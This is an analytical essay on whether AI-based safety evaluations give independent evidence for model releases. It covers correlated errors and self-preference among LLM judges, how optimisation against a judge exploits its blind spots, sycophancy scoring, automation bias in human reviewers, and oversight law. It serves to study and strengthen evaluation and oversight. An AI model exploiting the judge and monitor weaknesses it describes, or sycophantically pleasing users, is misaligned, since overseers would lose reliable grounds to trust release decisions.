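The sample has to include answers that the judge passed. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) recommend random review of unflagged cases because a judge cannot refer a failure that it does not recognise. They cite a test in which eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling an intact clinical note from the same note with a fact removed, though they were good at spotting added or altered content. A reader who checked only the notes that such a judge had flagged would miss most of the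 omissions.

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, had a Gemini model score 8,830 answers from Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth. Human raters then checked 73 answers on which the judge's three votes disagreed widely. If the judge had made the same mistake in all three votes on an answer, the raters would never have seen that answer. The raters were Keough and people from his immediate circle, including three relatives. Keough discloses this and treats their scores only as a consistency check. Under the three conditions, the human ratings fail on selection because the judge's votes determined which answers people rated.

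Experts who have looked at the right evidence can still disagree. Abou Mrad and his co-authors describe an audit in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same consultations but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags mattered. A committee that relies on one expert should check whether a second would reach the same view.

Sometimes no person has judged the evidence at all. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested automated recommendations on 540 job-interview answers written by GPT-5.4-mini. In the final test, excluding recommendations it withheld, one method's recommendations differed from the reference decisions only 3.8% of the time. But Alsayed acknowledges that the reference decisions came from AI-assisted annotation without independent human adjudication. The software also checked that each quotation it relied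 on appeared in the candidate's answer, but this doesn't establish that the quotation supported the conclusion. To satisfy the second condition, a person has to judge whether it did.

### What an independent check is worth

Suppose 10% of the models that reach a release committee have a serious defect, and the AI suite passes 95% of sound models and 20% of defective ones. Out of 1,000 models, it passes 855 of the 900 sound ones and 20 of the 100 defective ones. A model that passes therefore has a 20/875 chance, or about 2.3%, of being defective.

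A human-run test with the same error rates, but whose errors are independent of the suite's, would pass about 812 of the remaining 855 sound models and 4 of the 20 defective ones. The risk that a model passing both is defective falls to 4/816, or about 0.5%.

If the reviewer giving the second opinion only repeats the AI summary's conclusion, she passes all 875 models and the risk stays at 2.3%. The record then contains two favourable opinions based on the same piece of evidence.

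The general rule uses odds:

odds of a defect after a pass = odds before × (share of defective models that pass ÷ share of sound models that pass)

The odds start at 1 to 9. A pass on the suite multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, and a pass on the independent human test multiplies them by 0.21 again. Approval from the echoing reviewer leaves them unchanged, as does approval from a reviewer who approves every model, even if she has never seen the suite's results. The check must therefore be capable of failing a model as well as independent of the AI.

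Human grounds count as independent if the human tester is no more likely to pass the defective models that the evaluation suite passed than the ones it caught, and no more likely to reject the sound models that the suite rejected than the ones it passed. Two tests can meet this condition and still usually agree, since both will pass most sound models. The committee therefore needs to know whether they miss the same defects, which their overall rate of agreement doesn't show.

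### Whether a second model makes different mistakes

A second AI judge is much cheaper than a human test, and it would be nearly as useful if its errors were independent of the first judge's. Several groups have tested whether they are.

A committee can't establish that two AI judges are independent by checking that they come from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models,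 whoever made them. One Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong answer almost every time, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Shared mistakes also distort grading, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given that answer itself. When Kim and his co-authors used models as judges, each one overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider or family, and understated the accuracy of stronger models.

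Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allowed for the fact that good models agree by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Measures of this type therefore use

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

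and the one they devised also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

Goel and his co-authors had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models to questions with known answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. The researchers note that they have shown a correlation, not a cause.

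### How many votes a panel is worth

Work in 2026 has put a number on the evidence in a panel of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey sampling. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. He gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of these, the task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. On the main dataset *r* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2.

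When all nine AI judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Keeping only the best judge from each family didn't help either, and in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies.

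Kohli found that the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges on the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. This check matters because some of these "errors" could be defensible answers to ambiguous questions.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better response in 400 pairs with a reference answer. They were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A bank of ten weaker open-weight judges (five models with two prompts each) had a correlation of 0.21 on a larger set of pairs and was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

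Mixing strong and weak judges made the panel more independent because their errors overlapped very little. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. A developer that chooses judges for their diversity may therefore lose some accuracy.

Panels have some value. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated labels for online shopping, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from another family helped more than adding a new prompt for the same judge. Kohli found that model family made less difference, and in his tests the best single judge matched or beat the panel.

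Agreement among LLM judges is an especially poor guide where the standard is subjective. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with human raters on texts in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as the raters did, but their agreement with the raters was only 58–66% as high as the raters' agreement with one another. Most of that gap closed on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. "Unacceptable under the safety policy" is usually closer to a subjective criterion.

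These correlations can be put into the release example. If each of two tests misses a share *m* of defective models and their errors have a correlation of *r*, both miss a given defective model with probability m² + r × m(1 − m). The same formula applies to false alarms on sound models. For 1,000 models and the error rates above:

| Error correlation | Where studies found it | Defective models that pass both tests | Risk after two passes |
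|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full independence | 4 | 0.5% |
| 0.21 | Ten open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 7 | 0.9% |
| 0.39 | Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 10 | 1.2% |
| 0.56 | Three frontier judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 13 | 1.5% |
| 1 | A reviewer who echoes the suite | 20 | 2.3% |

These risk figures are only illustrative, because the studies measured mistakes on single items, not on whole models. They still suggest treating a second model as a way to improve the AI evaluation. A second model cuts the risk by perhaps a third to a half, which makes it worth using, but an independent test would cut the risk much more.

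Human testers won't always be fully independent either. In Kohli's data, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, roughly twice the figure for the model panel. He also took the human majority as correct, so his study can't measure how much a reviewer's mistakes overlap with a model's, and the 0.5% in the example is a best case.

### Judges that favour their own family

Besides sharing mistakes with related models, an AI judge may prefer their text. This matters when a developer's judge is an earlier version of the model under test.

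The effect is hard to measure, because a Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers simply because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) therefore held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Judges from four open-weight families made 9,312 judgments, covering every pairing of families in both orders, and no judge saw its own output. Qwen's answers won 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a lift of 7.6 points. All four families showed a lift, from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it remained after controlling for human ratings on a subset. The judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and allowing for this reduced the effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity was the cause.

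Other studies find a less consistent effect. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than their quality justified, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points on a health benchmark, but found no strong effect for the Llama family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark with frontier models as judges, found no strong pattern. Keough's Gemini judge was, if anything, slightly harsher on its own generation of models.

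Some of the earlier evidence was also weaker than it looked. A judge that can't answer a question may vote for its own wrong answer, but it might have voted as readily for another model's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations, and only 51% of the examples in previous findings remained statistically significant.

Using a judge from another model family is an easy precaution against a possible bias, but it doesn't guarantee that the two judges' errors are independent. To check, the developer has to collect human labels on a sample of cases and count how often both judges are wrong on the same case.

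### When models assess compliance

Developers may also ask a model whether a risk assessment meets a legal or internal standard. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 excerpts of technical documentation that GPT-4.1 mini had written for fictional AI systems. Three people with legal training rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to comply with a given article of the EU's AI Act. Ten models then did the same.

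OpenAI's o3 mini rated compliance above the experts' median in 54.2% of excerpts and below it in only 1.7%. On average it was 0.74 points too generous. A committee that used it to screen risk assessments would have approved too many. Telling GPT-4o, which was also generous, to be harsh and critical reduced its bias but worsened its other measures of agreement with the experts.

However, only five of the ten models gave higher scores than the experts on average. The other five gave lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so their individual scores matter less now than the finding that models given the same task erred in opposite directions. A developer therefore has to measure the bias of the model it uses.

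The experts varied too. One was on average 0.9 points stricter than the rest and another 0.6 points more lenient, and three of them rated the same credit-scoring excerpt 1, 5 and 5. On consistency alone, the best models might be preferable to a single lawyer. The reason to count a lawyer's opinion as a separate ground is that she can inspect the system, question the engineers and explain her reasons. If she only rereads the excerpt that the model read, she meets the first condition formally at best, especially if an AI system wrote or selected that excerpt.

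### Why the winner of a search looks better than it is

An optimisation output has a further problem even if the AI judge has no systematic bias. Suppose an automated search scores 100 candidate sets of safety settings. Their true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and each score includes a random error with the same standard deviation.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. With normal distributions, the highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5 above the mean. But true quality accounts for only half the variance in the scores, so the winner's expected true quality is only half as far above average, about 1.8.

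Each score is unbiased before the selection. Picking the highest introduces bias, because a candidate with a lucky error is more likely to win. Decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. The search is still worth running, since a candidate picked at random would have an expected quality of 0, but the committee should not cite the 3.5 as evidence of safety. A wider search increases the overstatement. With 500 candidates, as in the earlier example of safety settings, the winner scores about 4.3 but has an expected quality of about 2.1.

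The remedy is to test the winner again on data that the search never used. The new error is independent of the old one, so the new score will average 1.8. Rerunning the same judge on the same prompts would not work, because it would repeat much of the error that helped the winner to win.

If the judge has blind spots, new prompts aren't enough either. Abou Mrad and his co-authors note that a judge whose scores are used to select a prompt becomes part of the system it was meant to measure, because the search favours whatever the judge misses. They cite a study in which a new prompt cut unsafe overconfidence in medical answers by 24.7 points when scored by the first judge, but by 13.1 points when scored by a judge from another model family. The share of correct diagnoses fell by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model. The second judge's scores exposed part of the overstatement, but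 the harm showed up only when the diagnoses were checked for correctness.

They therefore argue that a judge that guides a change should not supply the only evidence for it. They want the new system compared directly with the version it would replace, on sealed cases and with criteria set in advance. The assessors should have had no part in developing the judge or choosing the new system, and should not know which system they are grading. These proposals are for clinical AI, and the paper says their feasibility still needs testing.

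If a developer runs ten finalists through a sealed test and releases the one that does best, it has used the test for another search and needs a fresh test to evaluate the winner. A developer that commissions five expert reports and gives the committee only the most favourable one has likewise selected for an error that happens to be in its favour, even though no AI system was involved. The record should therefore list every test and report that the developer commissioned.

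### Line-ups built around a face-recognition match

Police use of face recognition shows how a human check can fail when software has selected the evidence. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, for stealing watches from a shop. Software had compared a still from the shop's security video with a database of photographs and suggested an old driving-licence photo of him. Police put the photo in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She picked Williams, and police held him for about 30 hours.

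The line-up should hardly have changed the odds that Williams was guilty, though it looked like separate human evidence. The software had searched a large database for someone who resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then had to say who in the line-up resembled that man. Even if the software had found the wrong person, his photo would probably still be the closest likeness in the line-up. So she was likely to choose Williams whether or not he was guilty.

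Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Under the settlement, police may not arrest someone solely on a face-recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They also may not hold a line-up based on a match unless independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. These terms are more useful than a general demand for corroboration because they identify which kind of check the match contaminates. Evidence not influenced by the match, such as phone location records or stolen goods in the suspect's home, could still show that the software was wrong.

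A Washington Post investigation in January 2025 suggested that the problem extended well beyond Detroit. Of the 23 police departments with detailed enough records to examine, 15, in 12 states, had arrested people the software identified, with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. The newspaper also counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide, and found that police could have ruled out most of these suspects with basic checks, such as confirming alibis. The findings show that officers often stopped looking once they had a match and a witness who agreed with it, but they do not give an error rate, because many departments keep no usable records and wrongful arrests come to light only by chance.

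The EU's AI Act describes separate evidence differently. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. It exempts systems that support a human assessment "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The exemption's wording is useful, although the ban concerns predictions about people and so would not have covered the search that led to Williams.

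"Already" requires the human assessment to have its own basis before the AI system supports it. "Verifiable" means that someone else can check the facts, which excludes an officer's general suspicion. "Directly linked" requires facts about the crime itself, so a person's neighbourhood or nationality is not enough. A release committee could similarly require evidence about the particular risk, in a form that an auditor can inspect.

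The exemption has no rule about who may select the facts. An AI system could pick the 20 transcripts in which the new model refuses most firmly, and an expert could confirm that all 20 are safe. Her finding would be objective, verifiable and directly linked to the risk, but she would almost certainly have reached the same finding about a dangerous model. A developer that borrows the European wording should add Detroit's restriction that a person's confirmation of favourable evidence does not count if an AI system chose what they saw.

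## Arranging the review so that reviewers judge for themselves

A tester who learns the result of the AI evaluation before she starts can still end up repeating its verdict, even if she writes her own questions and reads every answer herself. Suppose the biologist on the release committee hears that the model has passed the safety suite, then reads an answer about growing bacteria that could be either textbook material or a useful hint to an attacker. She is more likely to call it textbook material because of what she heard. People tend to start from the first verdict they receive and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring.

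A developer can reduce the effect by arranging the review in five steps.

| Step | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer reads the raw material | An AI system's selection or summary hides a fault from her | Reading time, often days |
| She records a provisional judgement | The AI result becomes her starting point, or she invents her reasons afterwards | Extra work, and some poor first judgements that good AI advice would have improved |
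| She sees the AI output | She overlooks a fault that the AI caught | She may abandon a correct judgement |
| She explains any change | She drifts towards the AI result without noticing | Writing time, and some reluctance to correct a real mistake |
| She has the time, skill and authority to refuse | Someone approves who could not have done otherwise | Expert salaries and delayed releases |

In the release case, the committee could spend Monday and Tuesday reading the biologist's transcripts and a random sample of the suite's answers. Each member would file a written view on every severe risk by Wednesday morning. The members would receive the AI judge's grades and the one-page summary only after that, and would meet on Thursday.

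### Keeping the AI result from the reviewer

*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool that enforces this order. The tool, developed at the Australian science agency CSIRO, uses language models to assess documents such as grant proposals against set criteria. Reviewers must finish their own assessment before they can see the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side, highlights the differences and gives the AI's reasoning on each criterion, with excerpts from the document and the relevant guideline.

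The excerpts save the reviewer from repeating the whole assessment, but an AI system chose them, so she will probably miss a fault in a passage it left out. The tool also uses reviewers' comments to improve later evaluations. An AI that learns from the people who check it will tend to agree with them more, which makes that agreement weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a simulated review of one research paper but did not test whether withholding the AI's results improved anyone's judgement.

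Inside a company, asking people not to look at the results would probably fail, because news of a pass spreads quickly. The developer should restrict access and log who opens the results. Failures may need attention at once, but if the developer announced them and withheld passes, reviewers would soon learn that silence meant a pass. It should therefore keep every result from the reviewers and send failures to a separate safety team that can halt the release.

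A reviewer could still get her provisional judgement from a different AI. *AI’s human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) recounts a 404 Media report that several contractors who grade answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A developer should forbid this in the review rules, but the ban will be hard to enforce if reviewers are given more cases than they can read.

### How far wrong advice misleads experts

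Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Experience only partly protects against it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

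When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for the most experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI product was simulated. But the readers came to trust it in a realistic way. Reviewers would similarly come to trust a safety suite that had been right about a developer's last ten models.

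Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six fictitious cases. They could choose to consult GPT-4o's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received suggestions without errors. The other group, which received some suggestions with clinically serious mistakes planted by the researchers, scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning.

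Neither study had a group that worked without AI, so neither can separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy below a no-AI baseline. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. Committees may therefore be especially likely to defer to a summary of 2,000 graded answers, which is very hard to check.

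### Judging before or after the advice

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the order of review. In the experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases with witness statements and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Half the participants judged each case and then saw an AI assessment, which they could confirm or change. The others saw the assessment first. In the third case, the assessment contradicted the witnesses.

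Of the people who judged first, 66.2% got the third case right before they saw the AI's assessment, which was wrong. Only 36.8% of the other group, who had already seen it, got the case right. After the first group saw the assessment, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% with the assessment in front of them. The number of people in the first group with the right verdict fell from 49 of 74 to 32, so at least 17 gave up a correct judgement.

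Across both groups, only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong verdict outright, while 67 settled on "medium". A reviewer could similarly move from "do not release" to "some concerns", which may be enough to let the release go ahead.

A second experiment, with 260 participants and nine cases, had a similar result. People's first judgements were closer to the evidence when they made them before seeing the wrong advice. After seeing the advice, 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 29.5% of the rest. The participants were lay people and the AI was fictitious, but the evidence in these cases was deliberately easy. Real release evidence is more ambiguous, so reviewers may find it harder to stick to a correct judgement.

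The order therefore protects the first judgement but may do little for the final one, so an organisation that records only the final decision would gain almost nothing from it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party, such as an external auditor or a committee, should decide when the human and the AI disagree. Under that rule, at least 49 of the 74 people who judged first in the first experiment would have triggered a second look at the wrong assessment.

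The record of a model release should keep each reviewer's provisional judgement unaltered. If a reviewer was first against release and the suite's result was favourable, another qualified person should examine the evidence and decide between the two. That person will know the AI's result too, but will have a written objection to weigh against it.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several ways of making people stop and think. They showed pictures of meals to 199 people recruited online and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

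| Found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Had to decide, wait or click first |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The obstacles more than tripled accuracy on questions the AI got wrong, but people still did much worse on them than those without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, we can infer that accuracy on those fell from roughly 72% to 67%. People became a little less willing to follow the AI even when it was right. That is a reasonable trade for a release committee, for which wrongly approving a release is worse than wrongly blocking one, but it is less attractive where both mistakes are equally harmful.

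The researchers found no significant difference between deciding first, waiting and clicking, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer a provisional judgement over the other two. The better argument for a provisional judgement is that, unlike a pause, it leaves a record. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a developer that chooses its review software by asking reviewers what they like may well choose a less effective design.

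### Warnings and second opinions

Newer studies have tried to make people more suspicious of the outputs that are likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

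The rating averaged the opinions of three language models from different families, so it would not count as an independent human ground. It may also work less well on natural mistakes than it did in the trial, because the researchers planted the errors and the three models had no particular reason to share them. A developer could still use such a rating to show reviewers where to look again after they have made their provisional judgement.

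Warning reviewers that the AI can be wrong may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), a series of experiments on a simulated medical task, found that a warning reduced people's tendency to adopt the AI's bias. It found no evidence that the effect depended on whether the AI raised false alarms or missed real problems. However, the participants were not experts and may not have cared which mistake they made, whereas a release committee should care a great deal.

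### When to ask for written reasons

Many organisations ask reviewers for a reason only when they reject the AI's recommendation, which makes agreeing easier. If rejecting recommendations takes ten minutes of writing each and accepting them takes one click, an official with forty cases to finish has a reason to accept doubtful ones.

The UK Home Office built this asymmetry into Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, a casework tool that makes recommendations on EU Settlement Scheme cases, bail conditions and deportations. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained the training materials, reports that officials have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. The group has complained to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data-protection regulator, and attached the training guides for caseworkers and managers. This is evidence about the tool's design and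 doesn't establish how many wrong recommendations officials accepted as a result.

RisCanvi, the system that Catalonia's prisons use to estimate the risk of reoffending, makes disagreement harder in another way. If an official changes the estimated risk, a different person must validate the change. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the inmates it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. These figures do not prove that officials were wrong to agree, because a high-risk label can still be informative if most inmates' risk is much lower. But the second check applies only when an official disagrees, so it cannot catch the system's mistakes when the official accepts them.

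Asking for reasons in every case removes the penalty for disagreement, but it tempts reviewers to paste in a stock sentence or copy the AI's explanation. It also takes extra time on every easy case. No experiment described here compared the two policies, so the choice between them rests mainly on these incentives.

A developer can avoid much of the problem by asking the reviewer to give reasons with her provisional judgement. She does not yet know whether she agrees with the AI, so she cannot save effort by agreeing. Her reasons should cite particular transcripts or incidents, so that she cannot easily reuse a stock sentence.

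If a reviewer changes her decision after seeing the AI output, the developer can ask for a different explanation depending on whether she changed to approval or to refusal. To change from refusal to approval, she should have to identify evidence that answers her original concern, and "the suite found no problem" is not enough. For the opposite change, she need only point to the fault the AI reported. This discourages changes to approval, including some correct ones, but a wrongful approval is more dangerous than a wrongful refusal.

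### Time, skill and authority to refuse

None of these steps helps if the reviewer cannot say no. Suppose the biologist finds a dangerous answer the afternoon before launch, and her manager's bonus depends on launching on time. She may record her concern and approve anyway. The developer should fix the length of the review before it sets a launch date, and someone outside the product team should decide the reviewer's pay and whether she keeps her job.

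Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. McClune writes that most global companies will have to comply by December 2027 and complains that nobody explains exactly how to comply or who the overseer should be.

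For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. This is the opposite of the Catalan arrangement, because it requires the extra person when the organisation wants to rely on the machine.

The American rule on clinical decision support comes closer to a limit on primary reliance. By statute, software that makes recommendations to clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend her to "rely primarily" on it. Under the Food and Drug Administration's January 2026 guidance, the maker should make this review possible by describing in plain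 language what the software is for, what information it uses and how it arrives at a recommendation. Software for urgent decisions generally does not qualify for the exemption, because the clinician has no time for such a review.

Both laws focus on what the reviewer is able to do. Neither generally requires her to reach a judgement before she sees the output, and the FDA's guidance addresses software makers, so it does not require the clinician to carry out the review. The meal experiment gives reason to doubt that she will. Participants could read an explanation of every suggestion, but when the AI was wrong they found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. A developer's own rule should therefore require the reviewer to produce a dated judgement, as well as giving her the means to make one.

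### Green's case against human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that such policies can do more harm than good. Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted only decisions that were "solely" automated, 14 relied on human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

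Green first argues that people cannot do what these policies require. London police trusted a live face-recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but they did it badly. They typically did so to detain people whom the tool had recommended for release, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Giving reviewers more authority would not help with either problem.

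His second charge, which follows from this, is that an agency can promise that a person will check an unreliable algorithm and so adopt one it could not otherwise defend. The public feels safer, the vendor keeps its contract, and a junior official takes the blame when something goes wrong. On this view, a bad oversight rule is worse than none, because without it the agency would have to defend the algorithm on its merits.

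A non-sufficiency rule answers part of the first criticism. Most of Green's evidence concerns people who receive a machine's verdict and decide whether to follow it. The biologist instead collects evidence that the suite does not contain, and she can do so without knowing the suite's result. The studies he cites do not establish whether people do this well or badly, and an expert who tests a model for two days will miss things.

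The second charge is harder to answer, because a developer could point to the biologist's report to justify relying on an AI judge that nobody has validated. A more impressive report would make that justification more persuasive. As a remedy, Green would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public review and approval before using it. A developer can adopt the first two requirements by validating the AI judge separately and testing its reviewers, for instance with planted faults. To meet the third, it would need outsiders who can refuse approval. If the developer cannot show that its reviewers catch faults, it should not cite their review as a reason to trust the model.

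### When the rule lowers accuracy

Even honest, competent reviewers may make decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people using AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

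The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. In one of the experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, while people who saw the AI's predictions reached 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

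A later trial had a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. Their median score was 76%, not significantly different from the 74% for physicians with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Written cases suit a language model, since someone has already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts. Still, if AI evaluators keep improving and reviewers do not, the unfavourable cases will become more common.

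These experiments do not directly test a rule against approving on AI evaluations alone. In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and her co-authors studied, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision, usually about the same material. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to establish a benefit. The researchers also knew the right answers and could tell afterwards whether the people or the AI had done better alone, whereas a release committee rarely learns how many of the models it refused would have been safe.

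But the rule can lower accuracy even when the human check is excellent. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the suite wrongly rejected 45 sound models and passed 20 defective ones, for a total of 65 mistakes (93.5% accuracy). When models also had to pass an independent human test, only 4 defective models got through, but 88 sound ones were rejected, for a total of 92 mistakes (90.8% accuracy).

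The developer has stopped 16 more defective models but held back 43 more sound ones. If both mistakes do equal harm, the rule has made things worse. The rule is worthwhile if releasing a defective model does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as wrongly holding back a sound one (43/16), before counting the cost of the test. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the ratio is surely far higher.

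A weaker reviewer's test might still be independent but reject 20% of sound models and miss half the defective ones. She would then stop 10 more defective models and hold back 171 more sound ones, so her review would be worthwhile only if a defective release did at least 17 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal.

A developer should therefore expect the rule to lower accuracy where the AI is better than its reviewers, or where wrongful refusals greatly outnumber the mistakes reviewers catch. It may accept that loss for a major release. But it has little reason to require a reviewer's own grounds for every approval when approvals are frequent and easy to reverse, and past outcomes show that the AI does better alone. It could instead check a random sample and make a named person responsible for the results.

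## How AI developers justify releases when models help run the tests

No frontier AI developer is known to have published an explicit non-sufficiency rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, does not contain one, and neither did the 2025 editions of the equivalent documents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Later editions of those two documents could contain one.

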